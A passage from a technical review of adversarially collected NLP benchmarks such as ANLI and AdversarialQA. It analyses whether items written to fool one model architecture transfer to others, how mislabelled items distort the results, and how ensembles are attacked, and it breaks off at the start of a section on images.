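*ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2025) comes closest to such a design for encoders. It compares French RoBERTa, DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT (a newer, faster encoder) models, all pretrained on the same text. It also includes a second ModernBERT trained on a larger, more carefully filtered collection. On a French version of the inference task, RoBERTa scored 81.8%, DeBERTaV3 84.8% and ModernBERT 83.3%, while changing the text raised ModernBERT's score only to 83.7%.

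Here the type of model mattered more than the training text, unlike in the image studies. But Antoun and colleagues compared accuracy, not which items the models got wrong, and both collections consisted mainly of French web text. The DeBERTaV3 model also had a different pretraining task from ModernBERT and went through the text once, compared with about three times for ModernBERT. Only ModernBERT was trained on both collections, so the study did not test every combination of model and text.

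Computing time is the main obstacle to completing it. Each pretraining run for the base-sized French models took between 1,300 and 2,700 hours on an H100, a data-center chip. Five runs for each of the four combinations of architecture and text would take roughly 26,000 to 54,000 hours. Fine-tuning each of the 20 checkpoints five times on each of two datasets would add 200 runs that each need much less computing.

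A smaller experiment could at least test the explanation that Nie and colleagues favored. While developing RoBERTa, Liu, Ott and colleagues also used their improved procedure to train models on only BERT's 16GB of text. Someone could fine-tune one of these models on SNLI and MNLI and test it on rounds 2 and 3. If it did much better than the standard RoBERTa, and models newly pretrained on the full 160GB did not, the extra text would be the likely source of the weakness.

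## How transfer across architectures is tested

Nobody has run the full crossed experiment, but a smaller test can be done with published models, by collecting items against one model and giving them to the others. The result depends heavily on whether the comparison includes the model used during collection (the in-loop model) or a held-out model of the same class. In ANLI, BERT's advantage over RoBERTa appears two to four times as large when the RoBERTa is the in-loop model as when it is held out.

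### The transfer table

The standard way to present such a test is a transfer table, with a row for each class of model that writers tried to fool and a column for each class that researchers then tested. The covariance formula from Littlewood and Miller gives the expected error rate in each cell. Let q_A and q_B be the probabilities that models of classes A and B err on an item, and let m_A and m_B be their averages over everything the writers submitted against class A. If writers face one model at a time, then

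error of class B on items collected against class A = m_B + Cov(q_A, q_B)/m_A.

The first term is class B's error rate on all the submissions, and the second is the increase from keeping only the items that fooled class A. On the diagonal of the table, where both classes are the same, the covariance becomes a variance and the formula gives the error rate of a retrained copy.

An invented set of candidates shows how to read the cells:

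| Share of candidates | q_A | q_B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 70% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Models of each class err on 26% of the candidate items. On the items that fooled a model of class A, a held-out model of the same class errs 65% of the time and a model of class B errs 41% of the time. Selection therefore adds 39 points to A's error rate and 15 points to B's, and the 24-point difference is specific to A. Using the in-loop model to represent class A would inflate this difference to 59 points, because items are accepted only if that model gets them wrong.

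Items that fooled a strong model tend to be harder for other models too. A strong model fails on few submissions, so its m_A is small, and because the formula divides the covariance by m_A, a given covariance then adds more errors. This is one reason why the cells on either side of the diagonal can differ greatly. Another is that writers submit different items against different opponents, which changes all the averages from row to row.

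A fair comparison needs a held-out model of class A and the same fine-tuning data for both classes. It must also account for how good the models are at the task. Williams and colleagues mention that GPT-3, a large generative model that played no part in the collection, scored not much above chance on ANLI. GPT-3 might have done badly on ordinary items too, since its developers thought that language models were only beginning to make progress on inference. Its low score therefore isn't clear evidence of strong transfer from RoBERTa to a very different model.

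The best measure of ability for this purpose is m_B, the error rate of class B on all submissions, including those that failed to fool the opponent. Researchers rarely report it and usually have to use scores on an ordinary test instead. ANLI's training sets include the hypotheses that the opponents got right, so anyone could run another model on them, although nobody checked their labels.

Researchers can compare two classes of models, A and B, by taking B's lead over A on the items that fooled A and subtracting its lead on the items that fooled B. Ability and difficulty largely cancel out, because a model that is better at everything has the same lead on both collections, and a harder collection lowers both models' scores. Any remaining difference suggests that each class has weaknesses of its own. The cancellation is only approximate, since leads shrink when both models score close to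 zero or to chance.

### BERT on the items that fooled RoBERTa

Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on several of the same mixtures of data, so BERT can be compared with both the in-loop RoBERTa models and held-out ones. Unlike the in-loop models, the BERT models they are compared with were not trained on FEVER. This probably matters little, because adding FEVER to the training data of a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI and MNLI changed its scores on these rounds by about a point or less.

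| Test accuracy in percent | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| In-loop RoBERTa | 19.3 | 20.4 |
| BERT, same data except FEVER | 32.6 | 33.4 |
| BERT's lead | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Held-out RoBERTa, SNLI and MNLI only | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| BERT, SNLI and MNLI only | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| BERT's lead | 3.5 | 6.7 |

When BERT is compared with a held-out RoBERTa instead of the one used during data collection, most of its apparent advantage disappears in round 2 and about half disappears in round 3. The remaining lead is less than two standard errors in round 2. In round 3 the lead is nearly four standard errors, but it depends on the RoBERTa test score of 22.1%, which did not recur on the development set.

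BERT is the weaker model on ordinary items, though. It scored 86.7% on MNLI and RoBERTa scored 90.8%, so even a small lead for BERT is unexpected. If RoBERTa's four-point advantage carried over fully to ANLI, the part of the difference specific to RoBERTa would be nearly eight points in round 2 and eleven in round 3. It probably doesn't carry over fully, because neither model can do better than guess on items that are too hard for both. The figure for round 2 is therefore probably between 3.5 and 8 points.

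BERT's scores of 28.9% and 28.8% are also below chance, by about three standard errors each. BERT took no part in collecting these rounds, so it must share some of RoBERTa's tendencies toward particular wrong answers. In round 2, BERT scores 4.4 points below chance and the held-out RoBERTa scores 7.9 points below. By this rough measure, more than half of the weakness the writers found in that round was not specific to RoBERTa.

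ANLI can't provide the reverse comparison. Its round 1 items fooled a BERT model, and a RoBERTa model trained on the same data scored 47.6% on them, but Nie and colleagues report no score for a held-out BERT model on that round.

### Why the original comparison was unfair

Nie and colleagues based their claim that BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa have different weaknesses on other rows of their results. In round 3, they compared the in-loop RoBERTa, which scored 20.4%, with a BERT model that scored 43.5% and an XLNet model that scored 48.3%. But BERT and XLNet had trained on all three rounds, including about 100,000 items from round 3 itself, while the in-loop RoBERTa could not have seen any of those items. The comparison also has the usual problem that the items were selected using RoBERTa's own errors.

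When RoBERTa was trained on the same data as the other two models, it scored 44.4%, slightly above BERT and 3.9 points below XLNet. Nearly all of the apparent difference between the architectures came from the extra training data and the selection.

These fully trained models still show a hint of a weakness specific to RoBERTa. RoBERTa beat XLNet by 6.2 points on round 1, where the items had fooled BERT, but trailed it by 1.8 points on round 2 and 3.9 on round 3, where the items had fooled RoBERTa. The gap changed by about 3.5 standard errors between rounds 1 and 3. Some of that change may be due to compression, because scores on the later rounds are not far above what a model can get from the hypotheses alone. Compression could erase RoBERTa's lead, but it wouldn't explain why XLNet scored higher on those rounds.

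### An independent test with 18 models

Phang and colleagues later ran a cleaner version of the ANLI test, fine-tuning 18 pretrained models on only SNLI and MNLI and evaluating them on ANLI's development sets. On round 1, about half of the models scored at chance and the stronger ones scored well above it. On rounds 2 and 3, most scored at chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance on both of those rounds.

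This is the best evidence from ANLI that its annotators found something specific to RoBERTa. All the models had the same fine-tuning data, and the RoBERTa-Large models were held out. RoBERTa-Large was one of the stronger models on ordinary inference tests, so lack of ability can't explain why it did worse than weaker models here. The result also reduces the doubt about round 3, because RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the development set, which Nie and colleagues had not found.

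The result may not apply to all RoBERTa models. Phang and colleagues also tested RoBERTa-Base, but they describe only RoBERTa-Large as scoring markedly below chance. The weakness could be specific to the RoBERTa-Large checkpoint or appear only in larger models, or RoBERTa-Base may have been guessing more.

The other models' scores at chance are harder to interpret. The test may be difficult and most models may have no particular tendency on it, but a model would also score about one third if it shared RoBERTa's errors on some items and answered others correctly. Comparing the models' answers item by item would distinguish between these explanations.

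### Questions written against three readers

Bartolo and colleagues tested BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa on all three of their reading comprehension question sets, which other researchers later called AdversarialQA. Each score is an average over ten models trained on SQuAD alone with new seeds, so no score comes from a model used to collect the questions, even when the architecture is the same. The table gives exact match on the test sets in percent.

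| Questions | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written against BiDAF | 11.6 | 46.4 | 48.9 | 62.6 |
| Written against BERT | 8.6 | 24.4 | 31.3 | 63.9 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 8.3 | 17.3 | 16.1 | 58.7 |
| Ordinary SQuAD questions | 56.7 | 74.8 | 73.2 | not reported |

Every model does worse on questions written against stronger models. Even BiDAF does worse on the questions that fooled the two transformers than on those that fooled BiDAF itself. The questions that fooled BiDAF transfer much less to RoBERTa, which answers nearly half of them, and people do only about 14 points better. A test that people write against a weak model may soon stop being adversarial for newer models.

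BERT and RoBERTa are close enough in ability for the crossed comparison. RoBERTa leads by 6.9 points on the questions that fooled BERT, while BERT leads by 1.2 on those that fooled RoBERTa. RoBERTa's advantage therefore changes by 8.1 points between the two sets, about three standard errors. BERT's small lead means nothing by itself, since BERT also leads by 1.6 points on ordinary SQuAD questions. The questions that fooled BiDAF are a neutral baseline, because neither transformer helped to select them. RoBERTa leads by 2.5 points on those, so each transformer does about four points worse relative to the other on the questions that fooled its own type of model.

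BERT's score on the questions that fooled BERT is uncertain. It is 24.4% here but 18.9% in the retraining experiment, even though the models apparently had the same training data in both. The figures for BiDAF and RoBERTa agree across the two experiments. If 18.9% is correct, the crossed difference would be nearly 14 points.

Both figures are small compared with the difficulty the models share. RoBERTa's exact match is 57 points lower on the questions that fooled RoBERTa than on ordinary SQuAD questions, and BERT's falls by almost exactly as much. On the questions that fooled BERT, BERT loses 50 points and RoBERTa loses 42. Some of this shared loss would occur even without selecting the questions that fooled a model, because writers who face a model ask different questions from the SQuAD writers whether or not they fool it.

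The pattern remained, but was less clear, after Bartolo and colleagues trained the models on SQuAD plus all three adversarial sets. RoBERTa led BERT by 3.0 points on the BERT set and trailed it by 1.4 on the RoBERTa set. The researchers took this to suggest that each model class may have inherent weaknesses. But RoBERTa's advantage over BERT differs by 4.4 points between the two sets, which is less than 1.5 standard errors, so this could easily be chance.

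### A randomized version with doubtful numbers

Bartolo and colleagues could not estimate m_B, the share of all submitted questions that another model would have failed. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) used a design that can estimate it in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to write questions against BERT, against ELECTRA or with no model, all about the same pool of 10,000 passages. They then built three matching test sets from the passages where at least one question had fooled the opponent. The first set contains the questions that fooled the opponent. The second contains the same number of questions drawn at random from all those written against it, and the third contains the same number from the group with no model.

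A model's error rate on the random set approximates m_B for these passages. Subtracting it from the model's error rate on the first set roughly estimates the covariance term. The estimate is rough because the acceptance rule gave credit for partial overlap. The table shows exact-match scores for models that took no part in the collection.

| Opponent and tested model | Questions that fooled the opponent | Random questions written against it | Questions written with no model | Errors added by selection |
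|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, tested on RoBERTa | 7.3 | 28.6 | 32.7 | 21.3 |
| ELECTRA, tested on BERT | 23.3 | 56.7 | 63.8 | 33.4 |
| ELECTRA, tested on RoBERTa | 49.2 | 59.1 | 64.5 | 9.9 |

RoBERTa scored only 7.3% on the questions that had fooled BERT, but this overstates the transfer, because RoBERTa also failed on 67% of the questions that people wrote with no model to fool. It had trained on 23,100 items adapted from Natural Questions, a dataset built from real search queries, and scored 73.5% on similar questions, so the crowd workers' questions were evidently unfamiliar. When Kaushik and colleagues added 11,300 questions written with no model to fool to its training data, its score on the questions that had fooled BERT rose from 7.3% to 41.5%. Adding questions that had fooled BERT raised it to 49.5%. Ordinary questions by the same kind of writer could therefore produce about four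 fifths of this improvement.

The three models were nearly equal on the original development set (73.3, 73.5 and 74.2%), which should have made this an unusually fair comparison of architectures, but some of the published numbers can't be right. On the tests built from the questions collected against BERT, the rows for BERT and ELECTRA differ in only one of six figures, exact match on the questions that fooled BERT (0.0% for BERT and 7.5% for ELECTRA). A second pair of rows, for models trained on about half as much data, is identical in all six figures, including the standard deviations.

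That second pair contains the only held-out BERT with no crowd workers' questions in its training data, so there is no reliable BERT score to compare with RoBERTa's 7.3%. RoBERTa's scores on the two samples of questions written with no model are also odd. It scored 32.7% on one and 64.5% on the other, although both samples come from the same group of writers and differ only in their passages. If the ELECTRA results held, they would imply that BERT shares far more of ELECTRA's errors than RoBERTa does. Kaushik and colleagues released their questions, so someone could check these results by running the models again.

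They also tested their models on the development sets of Bartolo and colleagues, where the results did vary with which model the questions had fooled. RoBERTa scored 26.5% and BERT 8.1% on the questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 15.7% and 6.0% on those that had fooled RoBERTa. RoBERTa's lead shrank from 18.4 points to 9.7, close to the crossed difference that Bartolo and colleagues found. But BERT's scores were so near zero that they had little room to fall on the harder set. RoBERTa was right 3.3 times as often as BERT on the first set and 2.6 times as often on the second, a much smaller proportional drop.

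### Filtering with AFLite

Human writing is expensive, so transfer tables for human-written items have only a few rows. The AFLite filter makes it possible to build a large one, because it needs no new items. The filtering experiment of Phang and colleagues, with 18 models in each role, gives 324 cells per test set. They call the model used for filtering the adversary. For MNLI, their version of AFLite works as follows:

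1. Fine-tune the adversary on 10% of the training items, and use it to turn every training and test item into a list of numbers, its representation.
2. Pick 50,000 training items at random, fit a simple classifier to their representations, and use it to label the remaining training items and all the test items. Do this 64 times.
3. For each item, compute the share of these predictions that were right. Remove every test item with a share of at least 75%, and up to 10,000 of the easiest training items that meet the same threshold.
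4. Repeat with the items that are left, and stop when fewer than 10,000 training items meet the threshold.

The classifiers are never trained on the test items. Most adversaries removed more than half of the test items in the first pass. The procedure resembles a vote among 64 models, but they all use the same adversary's representation of the text, so they all lack any information missing from it. Phang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning and the filtering with three seeds each and averaged the results.

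Their main evidence of a weakness tied to the adversary is that a model falls in rank on a test it filtered itself. But a model's rank can fall without any such weakness. If a strong filter left only items on which all 18 models were equally good, their order would be random and each model's average rank would be 9.5. The best model on the original test would then fall by 8.5 places on average, whichever model had done the filtering, and the worst would rise by as much. On MNLI, filtering with the strongest adversaries squeezed most scores into a range of about ten points, so a few items could move a model several places.

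Rankings also change when no adversary is involved. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that changing only the mix of subjects in a test significantly shifted models' ranks in 53.3% of English comparisons and 54.4% of Korean ones.

A model's fall in rank therefore needs a baseline, and the natural one is how far that model falls when a different but equally strong model filters the data.

Random reshuffling still can't explain the whole pattern. It would have raised the ranks of weak models and left those in the middle about the same, but no model rose in rank on a test it had filtered itself. Filtering also lowered the adversary's own accuracy more than that of other models on average. Part of the difficulty shared by all the models may come from the labels, because AFLite tends to keep items on which human annotators disagreed.

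The effect also depended on the task. On two multiple-choice commonsense tests, most models scored far above chance even after the strongest filtering, and the stronger models mostly still outscored the weaker ones.

Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to measure an adversarial dataset's difficulty. Their conclusions about human-written items are tentative because their 18 models included only two that the writers had tried to fool, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large.

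### Training benefit transfers more easily

A dataset can help train a new model even if it no longer fools that model, so whether the training benefit transfers is a separate question from whether the difficulty does. In experiments by Bartolo and colleagues, a RoBERTa model trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions had an F1 of 22.1% on questions that had fooled RoBERTa. Training instead on 10,000 questions written against RoBERTa raised this to 41.0%, and training on 10,000 written against BiDAF raised it to 39.9%. The BiDAF questions gave about 94% of the improvement that the RoBERTa questions did, although RoBERTa could already answer many of them.

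The benefit also depends on which model is trained. Training BiDAF on questions that had fooled BiDAF did not improve its performance on other questions of that kind. Its F1 on them was 11.6%, compared with 15.7% after training on the same number of SQuAD questions.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether data written against RoBERTa would help ALBERT. An ALBERT model trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER scored 69.1% on about a thousand test items that experts wrote without a model in the loop. After further training on all 20 rounds of data, it scored 83.1% when the training items were written without a model, 84.6% when they were written against a fixed RoBERTa, and 85.8% when they were written against a RoBERTa that the team updated after each round.

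Most of the gain came from having any new items about the ten paragraphs. ALBERT gained 16.7 points from the best data, which was collected with the updated opponent, and 14.0 points from the non-adversarial data. The extra benefit from the updated opponent also seems smaller for ALBERT than for RoBERTa. RoBERTa made 26% fewer errors with this data than with the non-adversarial data, while ALBERT made 16% fewer. ALBERT's 2.7-point difference between the two datasets is only about one and a half standard errors if the two scores are independent.

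Neither experiment can show whether two architectures share a weakness. Training on the items can help a model by teaching it about a style of question or a set of passages, even if the model never made the errors the items were meant to exploit. For the same reason, a dataset that stops helping newer models may still have exposed a real weakness in the older ones.

### Partial tests of newer models

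Nobody appears to have made a transfer table for the language models of 2025 and 2026 using items that people wrote against each model. The closest work measures how models' errors coincide on existing questions. This gives some idea of the covariance between their errors, but it doesn't involve people writing questions with a model in the loop.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers 349 open models and about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with the 13% expected from random choices. In a regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures agreed on about 40% of the questions they both got wrong, which is about 27 points above random. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 points and sharing a company added 6.6, so most of the agreement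 above random was not linked to architecture. Even the 7.6 points may not come from the architecture itself, because open models with the same architecture often descend from the same checkpoint.

Forecasting gives higher figures that are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Any two models' errors therefore include the same outcome, which produces a correlation even when their forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half of the events happen and two models give random forecasts, independent of each other and of the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and that of each forecast is 0.0625, so the correlation between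 the errors is 0.25/0.3125, or 0.8.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety for Japanese language models, comes nearer to a transfer table because models from five families helped to filter its items. Its developers checked whether filtering had given those families an advantage, whereas a test that keeps the items that fooled a model puts that model at a disadvantage. The families used for filtering scored higher on average than the others, by a large and statistically significant margin. The developers attribute this to the strength of the Claude and GPT models among them. That may well be right, but a comparison between families can't confirm it without a second test that none of the models helped to build. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model used in both filtering and evaluation, so the developers could also compare it with other Claude models. But those models also differ in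 ability, and one overlapping model is too few to tell whether filtering or ability explains the higher scores.

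## Errors shared because items are mislabelled, ambiguous or hard

Transfer tables are reliable only if the labels are correct. Every model that answers a mislabelled item correctly is marked wrong, so enough wrong labels would look just like a weakness shared by the class of models.

Labels can be unreliable even when everyone involved is careful. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that instructions may not settle the right answer, and that people may reasonably read the same text differently. Their example is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of US English would say no, but some regulators have argued that it does.

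ANLI contains a similar case. In one round 3 story, Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing. The hypothesis was that he gave *some* of it. The writer meant this as a contradiction, and two verifiers agreed. The model answered entailment, which is logically correct, since anyone who gives all of something also gives some of it. Any model that reads "some" this way will be marked wrong, whatever its architecture.

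### How selection concentrates wrong labels

Suppose writers submit 1,000 hypotheses, 2% of them with wrong labels, and the model errs on 10% of the rest. It then makes 98 genuine errors and also disagrees with the 20 wrong labels, so about 17% of its 118 apparent errors are wrong labels. If a better model errs on only 3% of the correctly labelled hypotheses, it makes 29 genuine errors, and wrong labels are about 40% of the total. For a share w of wrong labels and an error rate m on the rest, the formula is

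w / (w + (1 − w)m).

As m approaches zero, the result approaches one. A perfect model's apparent errors would all be wrong labels.

Requiring an item to fool every member of an ensemble raises the share of wrong labels further, especially if the members are varied. In the example with a 10% error rate, the 20 mislabelled hypotheses would still pass if a second model also had to fail, but some genuine errors would drop out. Wrong labels would rise from 17% to 23% of what passes if the second model repeats 70% of the first one's genuine errors, and to 67% if the two models' genuine errors are unrelated. The same concern applies to newer tests made of questions that several language models all failed, such as Humanity's Last Exam. ANLI required only one randomly picked member to fail, so its wrong labels were no more concentrated than with a single opponent.

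All of these figures apply before anyone checks the labels. ANLI kept an item if two out of up to three verifiers agreed with the writer. If each verifier independently endorses a right label 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, this keeps 97% of the right labels and 3% of the wrong ones. It would cut a 40% share of wrong labels to about 2%. But verifiers can misread an item in the same way as the writer. If that led them to endorse wrong labels 40% of the time, 19% of the accepted items would still be mislabelled.

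### Label quality in ANLI

The linguist who annotated ANLI's development sets for Williams and colleagues disagreed with the label on 3.3% of the items in round 1, 2.5% in round 2 and 2.2% in round 3. One of these items, labelled neutral, pairs a context giving instructions for the limbo with the hypothesis "limbo is a type of dance". The linguist marked about another 3% as ambiguous. For example, whether a 2012 film "is 7 years old this year" depends on when the sentence was written. A later model that calculates the film's age from the present year may give an answer that differs from the label, even if the label was right when it was assigned.

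If these rates are correct, bad labels can't explain RoBERTa's low scores. The held-out RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 25.4% on the round 2 test. If 5.5% of that test was mislabelled or ambiguous and the model got all of those items wrong, its accuracy on the rest would be 26.9%, still more than four standard errors below chance. Wrong labels alone would explain the score only if 72% of the labels were wrong, assuming the model was otherwise as accurate as it is on MNLI. If the model merely guessed on the correctly labelled items, 24% would be enough.

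However, the linguist had to know each label to identify the kinds of inference behind it, and someone who already knows the intended answer may find it more convincing. Other reviews of inference data have found more problems. Bowman and Dahl cite a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that found 20% of the items from several inference datasets significantly ambiguous. *VariErr NLI* (2024), which aims to separate errors from legitimate disagreement, cites the same study as showing that such disagreement is more than noise. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42% of the items checked in two logical reasoning datasets, and correcting them raised the measured accuracy of language models by 11 to 23 points. These errors include faulty logical formulas as well as wrong labels, so the figure is weak evidence about ANLI, but it shows that a careful review can find many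 errors in a widely used test.

ANLI's verification records provide a second check. Nie and colleagues report agreement between the writer and the first two verifiers on the accepted items as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If one verifier dissents, one of the three pairs of people still agrees, which is the rate expected by chance with three balanced labels. Kappa therefore equals the share of items on which all three people agreed. It was 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68 in the three rounds, so 28 to 32% of the accepted items needed a third verifier.

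These values also put an upper limit on how often another verifier would agree with the labels. If a verifier agrees with each item's label with probability p, the share of accepted items with no dissent is 1/(3 − 2p). Setting this equal to kappa gives p = 1.5 − 0.5/kappa, or 81%, 78% and 76% for the three rounds. If p varies between items, its average is lower, so these percentages are upper limits, provided that verifiers judge each item independently. The verifiers were crowd workers, who make careless mistakes, but the percentages still suggest that many labels are less obvious than the linguist's figures imply.

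The records don't settle how many labels are wrong. In round 2, verifiers upheld 49% of the apparent errors, and 31% of the accepted items needed a third verifier. A simple calculation with two kinds of item, correctly labelled and mislabelled, can reproduce both figures in several ways:

| How often a verifier endorses a wrong label | How often a verifier endorses a right label | Wrong labels among accepted items |
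|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 3% |
| 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 30% | 87% | 28% |

The linguist's 2.5% fits the first row. But if verifiers endorsed wrong labels 30% of the time, wrong labels and guessing would be enough to explain RoBERTa's score.

Wrong labels probably account for some of the errors that RoBERTa models share on ANLI, but not for most. A correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong, so if wrong labels caused the low scores, the strongest models should have scored lowest. But in the 18-model test by Phang and colleagues, only the largest DeBERTa models scored above chance on rounds 2 and 3.

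### Stronger opponents leave more disputed items

When Bartolo and colleagues collected reading comprehension questions against three models, people could answer a smaller share of the questions that had fooled the stronger models. At least one of the three checkers matched the writer's answer on 87.95% of the questions written against BiDAF, 85.41% of those against BERT and 82.63% of those against RoBERTa.

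Selection alone could produce this decline. Writers fooled the three models with 59.4%, 47.1% and 44.0% of their questions. Multiplying these rates by the unanswerable shares gives the percentage of all submitted questions that fooled the model and were judged unanswerable, which stayed nearly constant at about 7.2%, 6.9% and 7.6%. Answerable questions that fooled the model fell from 52% of submissions to 40% and then 36%. Writers may therefore have produced faulty questions at much the same rate each time, while the better models made fewer genuine errors, so faulty questions became a larger share of those that fooled the model. The estimate is rough, because the team checked answerability only for the development and test sets, and some questions that nobody answered may have been valid but hard.

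The final test sets leave out unanswerable questions, so those questions can't explain the models' low scores. Even on the remaining questions, people scored lower when the questions had been written against a stronger model. A randomly chosen checker's F1 was 78.5% on test questions written against BiDAF, 76.9% on those written against BERT and 73.7% on those written against RoBERTa.

Phang and colleagues found the same tendency when they filtered existing datasets with AFLite. MNLI and SNLI include five people's labels for each validation item, so the team could measure how well people agreed on the items that survived filtering. Agreement on these items fell almost steadily as the filtering model got stronger. The items removed in the first pass had high agreement whichever model did the filtering. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving items were difficult, ambiguous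 or mislabelled. They did not measure agreement on ANLI, so this is only indirect evidence about items that people write to fool a model.

They also considered filtering with several different models at once. They thought this might reduce the unfair disadvantage to any one model, but would still favor disputed items, because filtering with each model they tried had that effect.

### What later models can show

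Later models can also be used to check disputed items. If a new model gives the intended answer for a good reason, the label was presumably right and the item answerable. The table shows what to expect from each cause of a shared error.

| Cause of the shared error | Careful people who haven't seen the label | Comparable models outside the class | Later, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Reject it | Fail | Fail more consistently |
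| Ambiguous item | Disagree with each other | Give mixed answers | Give mixed answers |
| Hard item | Agree with the label | Fail about as often | Improve |
| Class weakness | Agree with the label | Fail less often | Improve |

If a later model answers an item correctly, that is good evidence that the item is neither mislabelled nor impossible. But it doesn't show whether earlier models failed because the item was hard or because their class has a weakness. To find out, researchers need results from models of another class, as in the 18-model test, where RoBERTa-Large did worse than weaker models.

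In 2020, GPT-3 scored near chance on ANLI even with worked examples in its prompt, which made the dataset look very hard for language models. Williams and colleagues thought it might require "radically new ideas", and Kiela and colleagues took the score as evidence that models were still far from human performance.

Later models of the same general kind did much better. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six Llama and Mistral models on the round 3 development set. These were base models, without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. All six did poorly without worked examples, but one example helped a great deal, and the benefit levelled off at around ten. The larger models far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT, though none scored above 70%, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Language models have improved greatly since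 2024, so these scores don't show what current ones can do.

Even a score of 70% would show that many of the items were sound. If the model solved some items and guessed among the three labels on the rest, it must have solved about 55% of all items, because 0.55 + 0.45/3 = 0.70. At most 45% of the items could then be impossible or mislabelled. Some of the correct answers might come from the wording of the hypotheses, but ten examples give a model little chance to learn the writers' habits.

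A score of 70% would also be fairly close to the upper limit of 76% calculated above for a single verifier in round 3, so some of the remaining errors may be disputes about the label. Madaan and colleagues found this on MNLI when they examined 40 of the largest Llama model's answers that did not match the dataset's labels. All 40 items left some room for interpretation. For one of them, 31 out of 100 annotators had chosen the model's answer. Those annotations come from ChaosNLI, which collected 100 labels per item for parts of SNLI, MNLI and a third dataset. Similar data for ANLI would show how many of its labels most people reject.

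A model may also have seen ANLI's public items and their labels in its training data. Madaan and colleagues checked for this by finding eight-token sequences that the test items shared with the training text, then comparing scores with and without the overlapping items. Nearly every ANLI item had some overlap, probably because the contexts came from public sources. They found virtually no inflation of the scores, but they tested two smaller models that they had trained themselves, not the 405-billion-parameter one. The answers had been public for longer when newer models were trained, so a high score from one would be more convincing on newly written items of the same kind.

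Researchers could have several people relabel ANLI's test items without seeing the original labels, then test held-out RoBERTa models only on the items where the new labels agree with the old ones. If the models still scored well below chance, wrong or ambiguous labels would no longer be a plausible explanation for their low scores. Selecting items by people's answers is better than keeping only those a later model gets right, because selecting by model would favor items suited to that model's strengths.

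### Does an adversarial test measure the skill or the opponent?

Even with perfect labels, an adversarial test may be a poor measure of language understanding. Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting items on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. A model can do well on such a test by making fewer errors than the opponent (the model used to collect the items) or just by making different ones, because the test leaves out items that the opponent got right and the new model would get wrong. Developers could exploit this by avoiding the opponent's pretraining data, so that their model doesn't share the opponent's idiosyncratic mistakes. BERT benefited from the same effect on ANLI's round 2, where most of its lead over the in-loop RoBERTa disappeared when it was compared with a held-out RoBERTa.

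Bowman and Dahl also object that selection removes skills the opponent has already mastered. If the opponent handles negation well, few items about negation will enter the test, and a new model that handles it badly will lose few points. They would prefer ordinary tests that are larger, harder and better checked. But they see a use for occasional competitions that measure how hard it is for people to find valid items that fool each of several systems. People would attack each model directly, so no model would have to answer items chosen for another model's mistakes.

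Kiela and colleagues, the developers of the Dynabench platform, respond to objections of this kind without naming Bowman and Dahl. They argue that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for models used in critical systems. They accept that adversarial data can be unnatural, and recommend also testing models on ordinary data, every earlier round and any good fixed test. One of these other tests should then catch a model that has become worse at something the latest opponent does well. They propose mixed ensembles and repeated rounds to make a test less dependent on one opponent. They expect writers to find and exploit each new model's biases until those are fixed.

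The two sides agree on more than their papers suggest. Kiela and colleagues also want to measure how often people can fool each model, which is close to the competitions that Bowman and Dahl describe. Kiela and colleagues' advice to use other tests addresses much of the concern about missing skills, but mixed ensembles don't fix wrong labels.

Bowman and Dahl's criticism applies more to ranking models than to finding their weaknesses. A collection of RoBERTa's mistakes is an unfair test of whether BERT understands language better than RoBERTa, but it can show that RoBERTa models share particular errors.

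## Computed attacks on ensembles of different architectures

Kiela and colleagues gave human writers a mixed ensemble of only two architectures, but researchers have used algorithms to attack mixed ensembles of up to 64 models. In a computed attack, a program starts from an input that models classify correctly and searches for a small change that makes them misclassify it. This is much cheaper than having people write inputs, so researchers can vary the members of the ensemble and test the altered inputs on many models outside it.

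### Fooling the average

A common way to attack an ensemble is to treat it as one model whose output is the average of its members' scores for each label. The attack program searches for changes to the input that move this average toward a wrong label, within a fixed limit on the size of the changes. For images, it can use the gradient, which gives the direction of change in the pixels that raises the error fastest. Words can't change by small degrees, so for text the program compares possible replacements.

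An attack can fool an ensemble's average without fooling most of its members. If three models in a two-label task assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45 to the wrong label, the average is about 0.62, so the ensemble is wrong even though two of its three members are right.

### First results on images

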